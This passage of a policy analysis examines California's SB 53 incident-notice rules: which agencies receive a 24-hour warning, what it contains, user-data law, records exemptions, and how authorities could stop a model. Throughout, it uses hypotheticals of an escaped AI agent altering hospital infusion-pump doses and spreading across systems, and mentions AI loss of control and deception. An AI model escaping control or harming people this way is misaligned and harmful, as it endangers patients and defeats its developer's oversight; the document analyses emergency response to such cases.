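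Developers have a fair reason to keep phone numbers out of a public document, because numbers change and publishing them could attract prank calls. They could still publish which agencies they would contact for each kind of danger and keep the numbers in an internal plan. Regulators and local agencies could then object to a bad choice before an emergency.

### Two laws that name the recipient

California already has emergency reporting laws that specify whom a company must call, and the spill law is the closest in purpose to SB 53. Under section 25510 of the Health and Safety Code, a business that handles hazardous materials must immediately report a release to its local hazardous-materials agency and to Cal OES. The State Warning Center takes the call for Cal OES. A separate statute makes Cal OES the state's central point for spill reports and requires it to coordinate notice to the other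 agencies that may need to respond.

The spill law also covers a *threatened* release, so a plant manager who sees a tank about to burst has to report it before anyone is injured. SB 53 usually doesn't require an AI developer to report until an injury has occurred. It also allows 24 hours for the report, while the spill law requires it immediately on discovery.

This system works partly because spills happen at a known place, and the local agency that takes the report has usually inspected the site. But an AI developer may have no connection with the town where its model causes harm, and the local agency there may never have heard of the company.

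California's reporting rules for workplace accidents offer a different model. Employers must already phone the nearest office of Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, about a serious injury. Police and firefighters who respond to such an accident must notify Cal/OSHA too. Assembly Bill 2321, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, extends the responders' duty to serious exposures and requires them to notify the district attorney of the county where the incident occurred as well, according to the National Law Review. Responders must notify both immediately and must phone Cal/OSHA.

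Cal/OSHA must then immediately alert its own criminal investigators and the prosecutor, however it learned of the accident. For these accidents, the Legislature has specified whom to notify first, how to notify them, and whom to notify next, but SB 53 specifies none of these.

AB 2321 also shows the limits of naming a recipient. The law doesn't define "serious exposure", so a fire captain who knows whom to call may still be unsure whether to call. The recipients also need enough staff. According to National Law Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 3*, Cal/OSHA's investigators have acknowledged that they can handle only a portion of the 2,300 to 2,800 cases they get each year. The latest state budget gives them 14 more positions. An AI desk would get far fewer calls, but it would still have to be ready every night.

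AB 2321 is an imperfect comparison for SB 53 because it is mostly about investigating employers, and an ambulance has usually arrived by the time its duty applies. A five-minute delay while a firefighter looked for the district attorney's number would not cause a death.

A newer law on driverless cars specifies a type of recipient without naming a particular office. Senate Bill 1246, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will require manufacturers to notify local governments when their vehicles suffer a systemwide failure, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Most of its requirements start in July 2028. The Legislature didn't need to name each city, because the location of the stalled cars determines who gets the notice. SB 53 could use the same approach by requiring the developer to notify an agency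 in the area where people are in danger.

### Should SB 53 name one recipient?

The open clause is useful because it fits dangers that legislators didn't foresee. No single office can treat an outbreak, arrest a gunman and remove an intruder from a hospital's network. A developer that calls the right agency directly also avoids the delay that can occur when another office relays the notice.

During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the county fire department took more than 40 minutes to confirm one fire's location, according to a state audit described in the Los Angeles Times' *More failures found in L.A.'s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* (2026). A separate county office sent the cellphone alerts, and its evacuation order reached a group of zones in Altadena more than an hour after the fire department learned of a potential threat. Much of that delay came from checking the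 facts, so the audit doesn't prove that the handoff between the two offices was slow. But a central AI desk would also have to check the facts and hand off the warning, and its staff would know less about a model's behavior than firefighters know about fire.

The first argument for naming a recipient is that the developer would not have to choose one. Under the current clause, someone at the company must decide which agency has jurisdiction, whether it is appropriate and whether another law points elsewhere. A company with a good plan could do this in minutes, but one without might wait for its lawyers, who could take up to the 24 hours the act allows. A single number to call would remove that reason for delay. It would also let the receiving staff practice and give the Attorney General one place to check whether a notice had arrived.

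Making Cal OES the only recipient would be a mistake, though, unless the Legislature also expanded whom it can share the notice with. Under section 22757.13, as published on Counsel Stack, Cal OES may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The list doesn't include county sheriffs, city police or officials in other states. Cal OES could perhaps use its general emergency powers to call them, but its staff shouldn't have to research whether those powers apply while patients are in danger.

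The better solution is to copy the spill law and require two calls. The developer would contact an appropriate agency near the danger, as it must now, and would also phone the State Warning Center. The local agency could start work without waiting for the state. If the developer had contacted the wrong agency, the Warning Center could correct the mistake within minutes. The state would also have a record of the notice. For a cyberattack that might spread, Cal OES could alert other public bodies. It already offers them free membership in a national network for sharing information about cyber threats, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

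If a company calls two agencies, each may assume the other is handling the problem. A rule that the local agency leads until it asks for help would remove most of that risk. The second call would also take someone a few minutes during an emergency, a small burden for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

Newsom's administration has proposed changes to incident reporting, but the published summaries don't mention this one. In November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency released recommendations it had developed with four outside experts and in consultation with Cal OES, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,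 Anthropic releases* reports that the ordinary deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

A 48-hour report would get the facts to Cal OES much sooner, but a developer that called the wrong police department on Monday could still leave the state uninformed until Wednesday. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and a bill that changes the deadline in section 22757.13 could also require developers to call the State Warning Center.

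## What the notice may contain, and who else may see it

SB 53 sets no minimum contents for the 24-hour notice. A developer could probably comply by telling an appropriate agency that a critical safety incident has happened and may soon kill someone, even if the message left out the address. Privacy law usually allows the developer to add details about a dangerous user, but doesn't require it to. Which agency receives the notice mostly determines whether it stays secret and whether anyone else in government hears of it.

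### What a responder would need

The closest thing to a template for the notice is the list of four items that Cal OES must collect for the 15-day report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

In the hospital case, where an escaped agent tampers with infusion pumps, a developer could complete all four items truthfully without telling a dispatcher which hospital to call or whether the agent was still changing doses. It might enter 1 March 2027, a loss of control that caused bodily injury, a statement that an AI agent had changed the settings on medical pumps, and "yes" for internal use.

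| What a responder would need to know | Do the four items supply it? |
|---|---|
| What is hurting people, and how | Probably, in the short statement |
| Where the people in danger are | Only if the developer adds it to the statement |
| When the danger began, and whether it continues | The date, but not whether it continues |
| How many people are at risk, and how soon | No |
| How sure the developer is | Partly, through the reasons the event qualifies |
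| Whether the developer can stop the model, and whether it has tried | No |
| Who and where the user is, if a person is behind the danger | No |
| Technical traces to look for, such as network addresses | No |
| What could make things worse, such as cutting power to the pumps | No |
| Whom to call back at the developer, at any hour | No |
| Which other agencies already know | No |

The reasons an event qualifies will mostly interest lawyers. The answer about internal use is a little more helpful to a responder, because a developer can usually shut down a model that runs only on its own machines.

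There is a good argument against prescribing a form for the notice. An engineer who has just found the agent in the pumps may know only two of these eleven things, and if all of them were mandatory, her company might wait to give notice until it knew the other nine. A better rule would require the developer to report what it knows about each item and to call again when it learns more.

SB 53 doesn't clearly require a second notice. Under the text on Counsel Stack, a developer that learns more after filing its "initial report" may, but need not, file an amended one, and this probably refers only to the report to Cal OES. Suppose a developer warns the Fresno police on Friday, then learns on Saturday that the same agent has reached a hospital in Bakersfield. Its lawyers could argue that it has already disclosed "that incident" to an appropriate authority and doesn't have to warn anyone in Bakersfield.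 A court might treat the Bakersfield hospital as a new incident, especially if a patient there had been hurt, but a developer shouldn't need a court ruling to know whether it must give an urgent warning.

### What the Cal OES portal tells developers

The state's websites give developers very little guidance. The portal's public page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, does not mention the 24-hour notice, the 15-day deadline or any emergency number. It does reprint the rule that large developers send risk summaries every three months, and it refers readers to the full text of the bill for further information.

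The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, which collects public comments on the act's definitions, directs anyone reporting a critical safety incident to the same portal. An employee who followed the instructions on either page during an emergency would end up at a web form. Cal OES could turn the table above into a one-page phone script and post it beside the link without waiting for the Legislature.

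### User data under federal law

In the hospital case, the agent is working on the developer's own task and the evidence is in the developer's logs. The developer can hand them over without disclosing anyone's private messages. But if a person is using a model to prepare an attack, the police will want that person's name, location and what they typed.

According to a California Supreme Court opinion on the California Courts website, the federal Stored Communications Act generally bars covered providers from disclosing users' stored electronic communications unless an exception applies, such as the user's consent or a search warrant.

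Two of the exceptions are for emergencies. Under 18 U.S.C. 2702, as FindLaw reproduces it, a provider may give a governmental entity the contents of communications if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" to someone requires disclosure without delay. A parallel exception covers customer records, such as a subscriber's name.

The emergency exception for contents covers only communications "relating to the emergency", so one alarming chat doesn't justify sending the police everything a user has typed. It also allows disclosure only to government. If a user were planning to poison patients at a private hospital, the company could give the hospital his name, because section 2702 lets a provider share customer records with anyone outside government. But the emergency exception wouldn't let the company send the hospital his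 messages. It would be safer to send them to the police and ask the police to brief the hospital.

The federal act may not cover chatbots. Congress passed it in 1986 with services such as email and remote data processing in mind. A chatbot does process what its users type, but the act bans a remote computing service from disclosing contents only if the provider holds them solely for storage or processing and has no authority to access them for other services. An AI company whose terms let it read chats to improve its models might argue that the ban doesn't apply to it. In practice, OpenAI (2026) uses nearly the same emergency test as the act in its policy on government requests for user data.

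SB 53 doesn't change the federal rules. California can't remove a federal prohibition, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. SB 53 also doesn't clearly require developers to make the disclosures that federal law permits, because it requires them to disclose the incident, not the user's messages or identity. For example, a notice that someone in Fresno is releasing a pathogen might satisfy the clause even if the developer knew the person's name and left it out.

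A developer that owes the notice will nearly always be free to include the user's data, since SB 53's notice requirement and the federal exception both depend on a danger of death or serious physical injury. The federal exception is broader because it doesn't require a critical safety incident. In the hypothetical case of a user who plans to release a pathogen on Saturday, the company could give the police his name and the relevant chats as soon as it found them, although SB 53 wouldn't require it to tell anyone.

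The deadlines are less compatible. A developer that waited until the 24th hour to disclose a user's messages would have some trouble explaining why the emergency required disclosure "without delay".

### What California requires of the agency

The California Electronic Communications Privacy Act, or CalECPA, mostly restricts state and local agencies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 358 (Alvarez)* (2025) explains that these agencies generally need a warrant to compel a provider to produce communications. The act's emergency exception lets officers search a device without a warrant, but doesn't let them force a provider to hand over chats. If a developer's notice left out the user's name, the police would have to go to a judge or persuade the company to volunteer it.

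A judge could issue a warrant quickly. The American Civil Liberties Union's California lobbying arm told the committee that getting one can take as little as 15 minutes, though it was arguing about searches of tracking devices and had a reason to give a low figure.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 358* (2025), a proposal to amend CalECPA that stalled in committee, reprints the law's existing detailed rules. Under these rules, a provider may volunteer information if no other law forbids it. The agency must destroy volunteered communications within 90 days unless an exception applies. For example, a court can let the agency keep them while the emergency lasts, or if there is probable cause to believe they are evidence of a crime.

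An agency that obtains electronic information because of an emergency must also apply to a court within three court days and set out the facts. If the court finds there was no emergency, the agency must destroy what it obtained. *Search Warrant Special Procedures*, from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, therefore tells officers to seek a warrant even though they already have the data.

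CalECPA uses "receives" for volunteered communications and "obtains" for emergency information. A police department could argue that it only received an unrequested notice and so doesn't need to go to court. That would be risky, because the same provision refers to court approval of "emergency disclosures", which sounds like information a company has handed over. SB 53 doesn't address any of this. A fire chief or county health officer who accepted a user's chats might never have filed a warrant application.

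### Calling the company back

An agency that receives an incomplete notice will want to contact the developer again. OpenAI's policy requires every government request for user data to go through an online system. For an emergency request, an officer must give a name and contact details, describe the emergency, explain why there isn't time for a warrant, and specify which records are needed, for what period, and why.

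OpenAI therefore requires more from a police officer in an emergency than SB 53 requires from OpenAI. Some of these requirements are reasonable, since someone could pose as an officer to get a user's chats. They make less sense when OpenAI itself has just called the police. A developer's notice should include the direct phone number of someone who can answer the officer's questions without a new request.

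California's *Penal Code section 1524.4* (Public.Law) requires providers covered by CalECPA that serve the public in the state to keep a contact process available to law enforcement at all times. They must describe it to the Attorney General, who compiles the entries for local police. If an AI developer counts as such a provider, a local officer can look up how to reach the company. The developer's engineers have no similar directory of police, fire and health departments.

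### How companies decide to call the police

AI companies already refer some users to the police voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, describes the company's process. Automated tools flag an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. More serious cases go to a deeper investigation, in which the risk is rated using structured criteria. OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

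OpenAI's threshold is in one respect much lower than SB 53's, because the company doesn't wait for a reportable incident or for anyone to be hurt. OpenAI can also change its threshold at any time, as it did after a 2025 decision not to call the police.

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's published rule at the time of the attack was that it "may" refer a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, as quoted in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Standard. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police.

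On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself, according to DW. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

Later that month, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in June. It had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She said OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. She also promised direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement.

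According to O'Leary, some of this work took place several months before the letter, so OpenAI had apparently begun to revise its criteria before the attack. The letter does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. It does disclose that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes an April lawsuit claiming that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting an account flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". In September, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued in federal court in California. They allege that OpenAI knew of the plan and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to Claims Journal's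 *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). OpenAI says it saw no imminent plan.

### Why SB 53 would probably not have covered Tumbler Ridge

SB 53 wasn't law in June 2025, but it probably wouldn't require a notice if the same thing happened today. Nobody has reported that the shooter stole model weights, that the model escaped anyone's control, or that it deceived OpenAI. The only other kind of incident the law covers is harm from a catastrophic risk.

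The attack killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), while The Standard gives 27 injured. Both totals are below the act's threshold of more than 50 people. Even a much higher toll probably wouldn't have qualified, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover a model that talks to a user about a shooting. OpenAI also reviewed the account before anyone had been hurt.

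Removing the requirement for a critical safety incident might not have changed the outcome either. OpenAI thought the danger wasn't imminent, so it didn't call the police, and SB 53 also requires an imminent risk. To cover a case like this one, the Legislature would need to set a lower standard, perhaps a credible threat of death, whether or not it is imminent. That would produce many more mistaken referrals, since people also use chatbots to write fiction about violence, research its history and vent their anger.

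SB 53 matters more when a model acts by itself, because OpenAI's referral process reviews what users do and an escaped agent may not have a user.

### Whether the public can get the notice

The California Public Records Act lets people request documents from state and local agencies. Section 22757.13(f) exempts from these requests critical safety incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services". The Legislature explained that such reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

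That reason applies even more strongly to a warning about an emergency still in progress. The exemption probably covers a 24-hour notice given to Cal OES, because the same section requires the notice. But the exemption doesn't mention police departments, fire departments or health officers, so SB 53 doesn't clearly protect a notice given to the Fresno police.

Other exemptions in the Public Records Act might keep the notice from disclosure. The act protects many law enforcement investigation files, and that exemption would probably cover a notice about a suspected crime. A health officer tracing an outbreak would have a weaker claim to it, and might have to rely on the act's general balancing test and show that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure.

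A court is unlikely to extend SB 53's exemption to fill the gap. Although SB 53 is to be interpreted liberally, the California Constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly. Outside California, the exemption has no force. Police in Reno would follow Nevada's records law, and the FBI would follow the federal Freedom of Information Act.

The gap probably matters little during the emergency itself. An agency normally has ten days to decide whether a requested record is public, and the outcome for the patients will be settled by then. The longer-term worry is that a developer's lawyers might remove technical details from the notice to keep them out of a public file. These could include an unrepaired security flaw or the method someone used to get around a model's safeguards, which a hospital's computer staff might need to know. The developer could avoid some of this by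 giving the details over the phone to the person who needs them.

The Legislature could extend the exemption to every authority that receives a notice, but it should set a time limit. A permanent exemption might prevent the public from learning that the police had received a warning and ignored it.

SB 53 also requires Cal OES, but not local agencies, to restrict "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. This rule appears next to the one on quarterly risk summaries and may cover only those summaries. Read literally, it also covers an incident report in which the developer answered "yes" to the question about internal use, so that answer could determine who at Cal OES may read the report.

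### Who passes the information on

Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with state and federal officials, but subdivision (e) does not list local agencies as recipients. Cal OES therefore has clearer authority to send a report about an incident in Fresno to federal officials than to the Fresno police. Before sharing a report, either office must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security.

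Cal OES may also decide not to forward a report, even one saying that people are in danger, and SB 53 gives neither the Governor nor any other agency a right to demand it. The Attorney General's power to share reports is probably left over from the drafts in which developers reported to that office. Under the enacted version, the Attorney General can share an incident report only if someone else supplies it.

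SB 53 does not require the agency that gets the 24-hour notice to tell Cal OES. In a large emergency, a sheriff would probably call the state for help anyway. But if one patient had been hurt and the developer had stopped the agent by morning, the sheriff might record the call as a computer crime and close the case. An officer could perhaps report the incident through the Cal OES portal as a member of the public, but Cal OES might never review the report.

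### What the annual report will leave out

Cal OES's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a new one every January after that. These anonymized reports cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so they will not include an emergency known only to a police department.

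A developer probably must file the 15-day report as well, and the incident would then be counted in the annual reports. But the 15-day report needn't mention the 24-hour notice, so legislators could read the annual reports for years without learning whether any developer had ever sent one.

The first report may also make it look as if little happened in 2026. It probably won't include the year's best-known incident, the intrusion into Hugging Face, because Cal OES decided that the intrusion fell below the threshold. A case like Tumbler Ridge wouldn't be included either.

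The report will be hard to anonymize because there are so few frontier developers and so few reportable incidents. If it described a single loss of control at a hospital, local journalists could probably identify the hospital and then the company. Cal OES must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so it may publish little more than the number of incidents.

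Even a count would be useful if it included the 24-hour notices. The Stored Communications Act requires the US Attorney General to tell Congress each year how many accounts were involved in emergency disclosures to the Justice Department. California could similarly require each agency that receives a notice to send Cal OES the date, the developer's name and the kind of danger. Cal OES could then publish a total without identifying anyone.

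For now, CalECPA may create a better public record of some emergencies than SB 53 does. According to the Alameda County prosecutors' guidance, police who obtain user data but can't identify whose it is must send details to the California Department of Justice. The department must publish these reports online within 90 days, though it may remove names, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*. This record would exist only if the developer chose to include user data in its notice.

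## What a receiving agency could do with the notice

An agency that received the 24-hour notice could often protect the people in danger, but it could rarely stop the model. Usually only the developer can shut the model down, and SB 53 doesn't let any public body order it to do so. Most local agencies would also need outside help to work out how an AI agent got into a system and whether it had left anything behind.

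| Ability | Who has the legal power | Who has the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the notice | Any agency may ask questions, but SB 53 doesn't make the developer answer them | The developer's engineers, and specialists at the FBI, CISA and Cal-CSIC |
| Stopping the model | The developer, a court, and perhaps the Governor in a declared emergency | The developer, or whoever runs the computers the model is using |
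| Protecting people from its effects | Hospital and utility managers, police, fire departments and health officers | Mostly the same people, who already do this work |

### Understanding the notice

A police dispatcher can send help to a hospital without knowing how an AI model works. But if an AI agent has been changing doses on infusion pumps there, someone with technical knowledge then has to find out whether it left a program running on the hospital's computers, whether it still has a working password, and which other hospitals use the same system.

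Cal-CSIC has staff who can investigate questions like these. Under *Government Code section 8586.5*, its main job is to make cyber incidents in California rarer and less severe. The Legislature also required it to set up a Cyber Incident Response Team as the state's "primary unit" for leading the response to cyber threats. According to Cal OES, the center's rapid-response services are identifying, containing and eradicating threats, and it also offers forensic work on disks, memory and networks. AI agents break into computers with many of the methods that human hackers use, so most of this skill should carry over.

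Responders would struggle most to discover that a frontier model was involved. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the Assembly in August 2026 that it would be very difficult to identify which attacks came from one, according to the CalMatters transcript. Hugging Face's experience supports him, since the company recognized that an intruder was an AI but couldn't tell whose it was. A developer could provide that information in a one-sentence notice.

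Safety restrictions on AI tools may also hinder responders who use them. Dr. Gleason, who leads the cyber and infrastructure resilience program at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the same hearing that such restrictions on leading commercial models had blocked Hugging Face from processing data about the attack. The company finished its investigation with a Chinese model it could download and run itself. Cal-CSIC's analysts could lose hours the same way unless developers had already approved them for less restricted access. Anthropic runs a verification program for defenders, which one of its representatives urged critical organizations to join.

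Cal OES has also hired at least one person who knows frontier AI policy well. Michael Chen co-wrote the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53 while at the University of Oxford and now works at Cal OES, according to the author notes in Ziosi. His hiring is a good sign, but it doesn't show that Cal OES could put an AI specialist on the phone at night.

Local agencies have fewer resources. McClellan described a shortage of people qualified to manage complex systems as one of the biggest problems facing state and local organizations. A city police department may have a detective who investigates computer crime, but that detective is unlikely to answer the first call. The department could still do useful work if the developer kept an engineer on the line to answer questions.

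### Who can stop the model

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can usually stop it in minutes. It has strong reasons to, because it will face lawsuits and perhaps a criminal investigation if patients die while its engineers do nothing. But a developer may hesitate if it doubts that its model is the cause, or if shutting the model down would cut off thousands of other customers. OpenAI's staff let their hacking test continue after the first alert in June 2026.

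SB 53 gives the receiving agency no way to make a hesitant developer act. The enacted text provides only for a civil penalty afterward, and only if a large developer broke a commitment in its safety framework. The act doesn't require the framework to include a shutdown commitment.

The federal government has shown that a public authority can get a model switched off quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those working at Anthropic, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer to be sure of complying. aicentral reported in the newsletter *Grounded* that requests to the models were returning errors by 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the directive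 arrived.

The order probably wouldn't have worked as well against an escaped agent. It restricted who could use the models, so it didn't clearly forbid Anthropic's American staff from running them in a test, and it couldn't have removed a copy from someone else's computer. Fortune (2026) also reported that the order came from the US Commerce Department, where a developer would have little reason to send a 24-hour notice.

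The case also shows the risk of ordering a shutdown on thin evidence. Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to involve a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute, but the government relaxed the controls on 30 June, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Customers lost access for more than two weeks over a danger that the two sides never publicly agreed existed.

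### Warrants, court orders and emergency powers

Several general laws could help an agency to stop a model, though the Legislature wrote none of them with AI agents in mind.

Police can get a **search warrant** to copy data or seize computers, but a warrant doesn't order a company to run its software differently, and officers who seized the wrong server might leave the agent running. A California warrant for a felony also needs evidence of a crime, and a crime usually requires a person with a guilty state of mind. A developer that tells the police its agent acted alone may weaken the argument for a warrant, though police could still argue that they didn't yet know whether a person was responsible.

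Officers don't need a warrant to enter a building if they reasonably believe someone faces imminent serious harm. That could justify entering a data center in Sacramento to disconnect a machine that was harming patients in Fresno. The officers would need to know which machine to disconnect, though, and disconnecting it might stop services other people depend on. If the data center were in Oregon, they would need Oregon police to enter it.

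The FBI has wider reach. Federal judges can authorize it to access computers remotely in some hacking cases, and in 2021 it removed malicious code, with court approval, from hundreds of privately owned email servers across the country. It could perhaps remove traces of an escaped AI agent in the same way. But the FBI had time to prepare the 2021 operation, and the code it removed was already known and wasn't evading removal.

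An **injunction** is the most direct way to make a developer act. The Attorney General, a district attorney or a city attorney can sue over a public nuisance, and a judge can issue a temporary order the same day if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The lawyers would need sworn evidence that the model was causing the danger, and the developer might be the only one who had it then. An injunction would suit an incident lasting days better than one that might kill a patient within the hour.

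**Health officers** have strong powers over disease, including isolation and quarantine, but none that clearly covers software. Once a health officer declares a local health emergency, state law allows the officer to demand information about a dangerous substance that someone has released. If a user had made a pathogen with a model's help, the officer could try to use that power to learn what the model had told the user. The developer might object that the law covers the substance, not the conversation, and federal limits on disclosing user data would still apply.

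The **Governor** has the broadest power, but only in a large emergency. The *California Emergency Services Act* (1970) covers natural, man-made and war-caused emergencies. *SB 532* (2018) dealt with cyberterrorism as a ground for declaring an emergency, and *Cal. Government Code § 8558* (2026) lists it with fires, floods and epidemics.

An escaped AI agent with no human attacker behind it might not count as cyberterrorism, but that probably wouldn't disqualify the incident, because the list of causes begins with "such as". Size would be a bigger obstacle, since the emergency has to be too large, or likely to become too large, for any single city or county to handle. Malfunctioning pumps at one hospital wouldn't qualify, but an agent spreading through hospitals in ten counties probably would.

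During a state of emergency, the Governor can exercise the state's full police power in the affected area, issue orders with the force of law, and commandeer private property if the state pays for it. The Governor could therefore probably order a San Francisco developer to shut down a model, if the declared area included San Francisco as well as the places where people were in danger. In 2021, a state appeals court upheld broad use of these powers during the pandemic, which would help the state defend such an order. The developer could still challenge the order, and it would have little direct effect on computers outside California.

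A city or county can declare its own emergency, but might have more trouble giving orders to a developer. SB 53 overrides local laws adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the act's legislative digest. A developer could argue that this covers a local emergency order to shut down its model, but the argument wouldn't apply to an order for a hospital to disconnect its pumps.

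### When nobody has a switch

If a model's weights have been stolen or published, shutting down the developer's servers doesn't affect copies held by others. According to CalMatters, Gleason told the Assembly that after a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't add safeguards, revoke access or see how people are using the model.

An agency could still look for the computers running a stolen model. The largest models need a lot of specialized hardware, so a thief might have to rent it, and the company renting it out could close the account. An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to have procedures for assessing whether a customer intended to deploy a model the bill covered. Thieves could have lied or rented hardware abroad, but the records might have given investigators a lead.

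An agent's actions can also cause harm after the model has stopped. The agent might have changed a password, corrupted a database or installed an ordinary program that runs without any AI. The danger may continue even if the developer truthfully reports that it has shut the model down, so the receiving agency should always ask what the agent changed.

### Protecting people from the effects

The people who run the affected equipment are usually best placed to prevent injuries. A nurse can set an infusion pump by hand, and a hospital's IT staff can disconnect it from the network. The police may have no clear power to make a private hospital take these steps, but they would rarely need it once the hospital understood the danger.

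Utilities face a harder choice, because disconnecting a water plant's control system might stop an agent from changing the chlorine level but could also leave part of a city without water. An operator with enough staff could run the plant manually. The operator should decide whether to disconnect, rather than a police officer or the AI developer, but would need the developer's best estimate of what the agent was trying to do.

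Warnings need similar care. County officials can send alerts to every phone in an area, which makes sense if the water is unsafe to drink. For the infusion pumps, a public alert could do more harm than good by keeping people having heart attacks away from the emergency room. Calling every hospital that uses the same pump system would reach far fewer people, but nearly all of them could act.

A developer's information could also improve medical care. Doctors treating a patient after a wrong dose need to know the drug, the amount and the time, which the agent's logs may show. In an outbreak, a user's conversations with the model might show which drugs the user had tried to make the pathogen resistant to. Without that information, doctors could waste days on drugs that don't work.

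If the emergency grew, California's mutual aid system would let local governments borrow police, firefighters and medical staff from their neighbors. Cyber specialists are harder to borrow because there are fewer of them. Cal-CSIC can call in people from the California Military Department when an incident exceeds its own capacity, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025).

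Some victims might have nobody ready to receive the warning. Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director who testified in August, said California has more than 1,300 water districts, some of them very small. Cal OES was trying to reach the districts that needed help by working through their counties. Gleason described attacks that July that reached the systems controlling physical equipment at water infrastructure in Minnesota and several other states.

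### How prepared the state is

Snow's testimony suggests that California was still writing its plan for AI incidents more than seven months after SB 53 took effect. He said Cal-CSIC "is establishing" standard procedures so that the state would have clear response options and involve the right agencies when someone reported a severe AI incident. A separate playbook for sharing information between the cybersecurity and AI communities was still in development. He told legislators that the state must plan for AI-specific incident response.

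Snow was more confident about the state's cybersecurity in general. He said California was better prepared than a few other states but shouldn't become complacent, and that Cal-CSIC was in direct contact with the FBI, CISA and the regional fusion centers. An analyst who already knows an FBI agent can skip several phone calls in an emergency. But Snow was assessing his own agency, and he gave no figures for how fast it could respond.

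The Cal OES spending report is more detailed, though most of its data are from July 2023 to June 2024, well before SB 53. Cal-CSIC's 2023–24 budget request included 26 positions for work ranging from incident response to policy. All but two had been filled by the time of the report, despite a state hiring pause in the summer of 2024. The report attributes some of the difficulty in recruiting to outdated job classifications. It also cites an outside survey in which 54 percent of respondents said their pay wasn't competitive.

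Cal-CSIC's analysts were already busy before they were asked to handle frontier AI incidents. They issued 111 advisories that year, often working beyond standard hours, and Cal OES estimated that existing requirements to analyze threats from generative AI would require analysts to increase their output by 200 percent. The center may have grown since then, but its workload has also grown.

Its equipment suits some emergencies better than others. The forensics lab was fully operational and had supported federal investigations. The lab for operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical machinery, covered only the energy sector and used older equipment donated by one utility. Cal OES wanted to add water and communications next. Staff trained there would know something about protecting a power substation but might never have seen the software that runs a hospital's infusion pumps.

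Cal-CSIC also depends heavily on cooperation. According to the report, it relied on outside organizations to report incidents voluntarily and needed their consent to keep information about their computer systems. The report says, as Cal OES does elsewhere, that the center's response team assists the law enforcement agencies with jurisdiction over a cybercrime. The California Highway Patrol, one of the center's partners, can supply officers who have police powers, but Cal-CSIC's analysts would still need the hospital's permission or a court order to examine its servers.

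California has practiced for large cyberattacks, but Cal OES's report doesn't describe any exercise in which an AI developer reported that its own agent had escaped. In June 2024, more than 200 participants, including military and civilian teams, worked through a mass-catastrophe scenario in the state in an exercise called Cyber Dawn. Cal-CSIC also joined Cyber Storm, an international exercise, that April. Cal-CSIC's own exercise program held no exercises in the 2023–24 fiscal year and began in August 2024. Monthly three-day courses now train up to 20 people at a time in threat hunting and incident response.

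### Does SB 53 need an emergency response mechanism?

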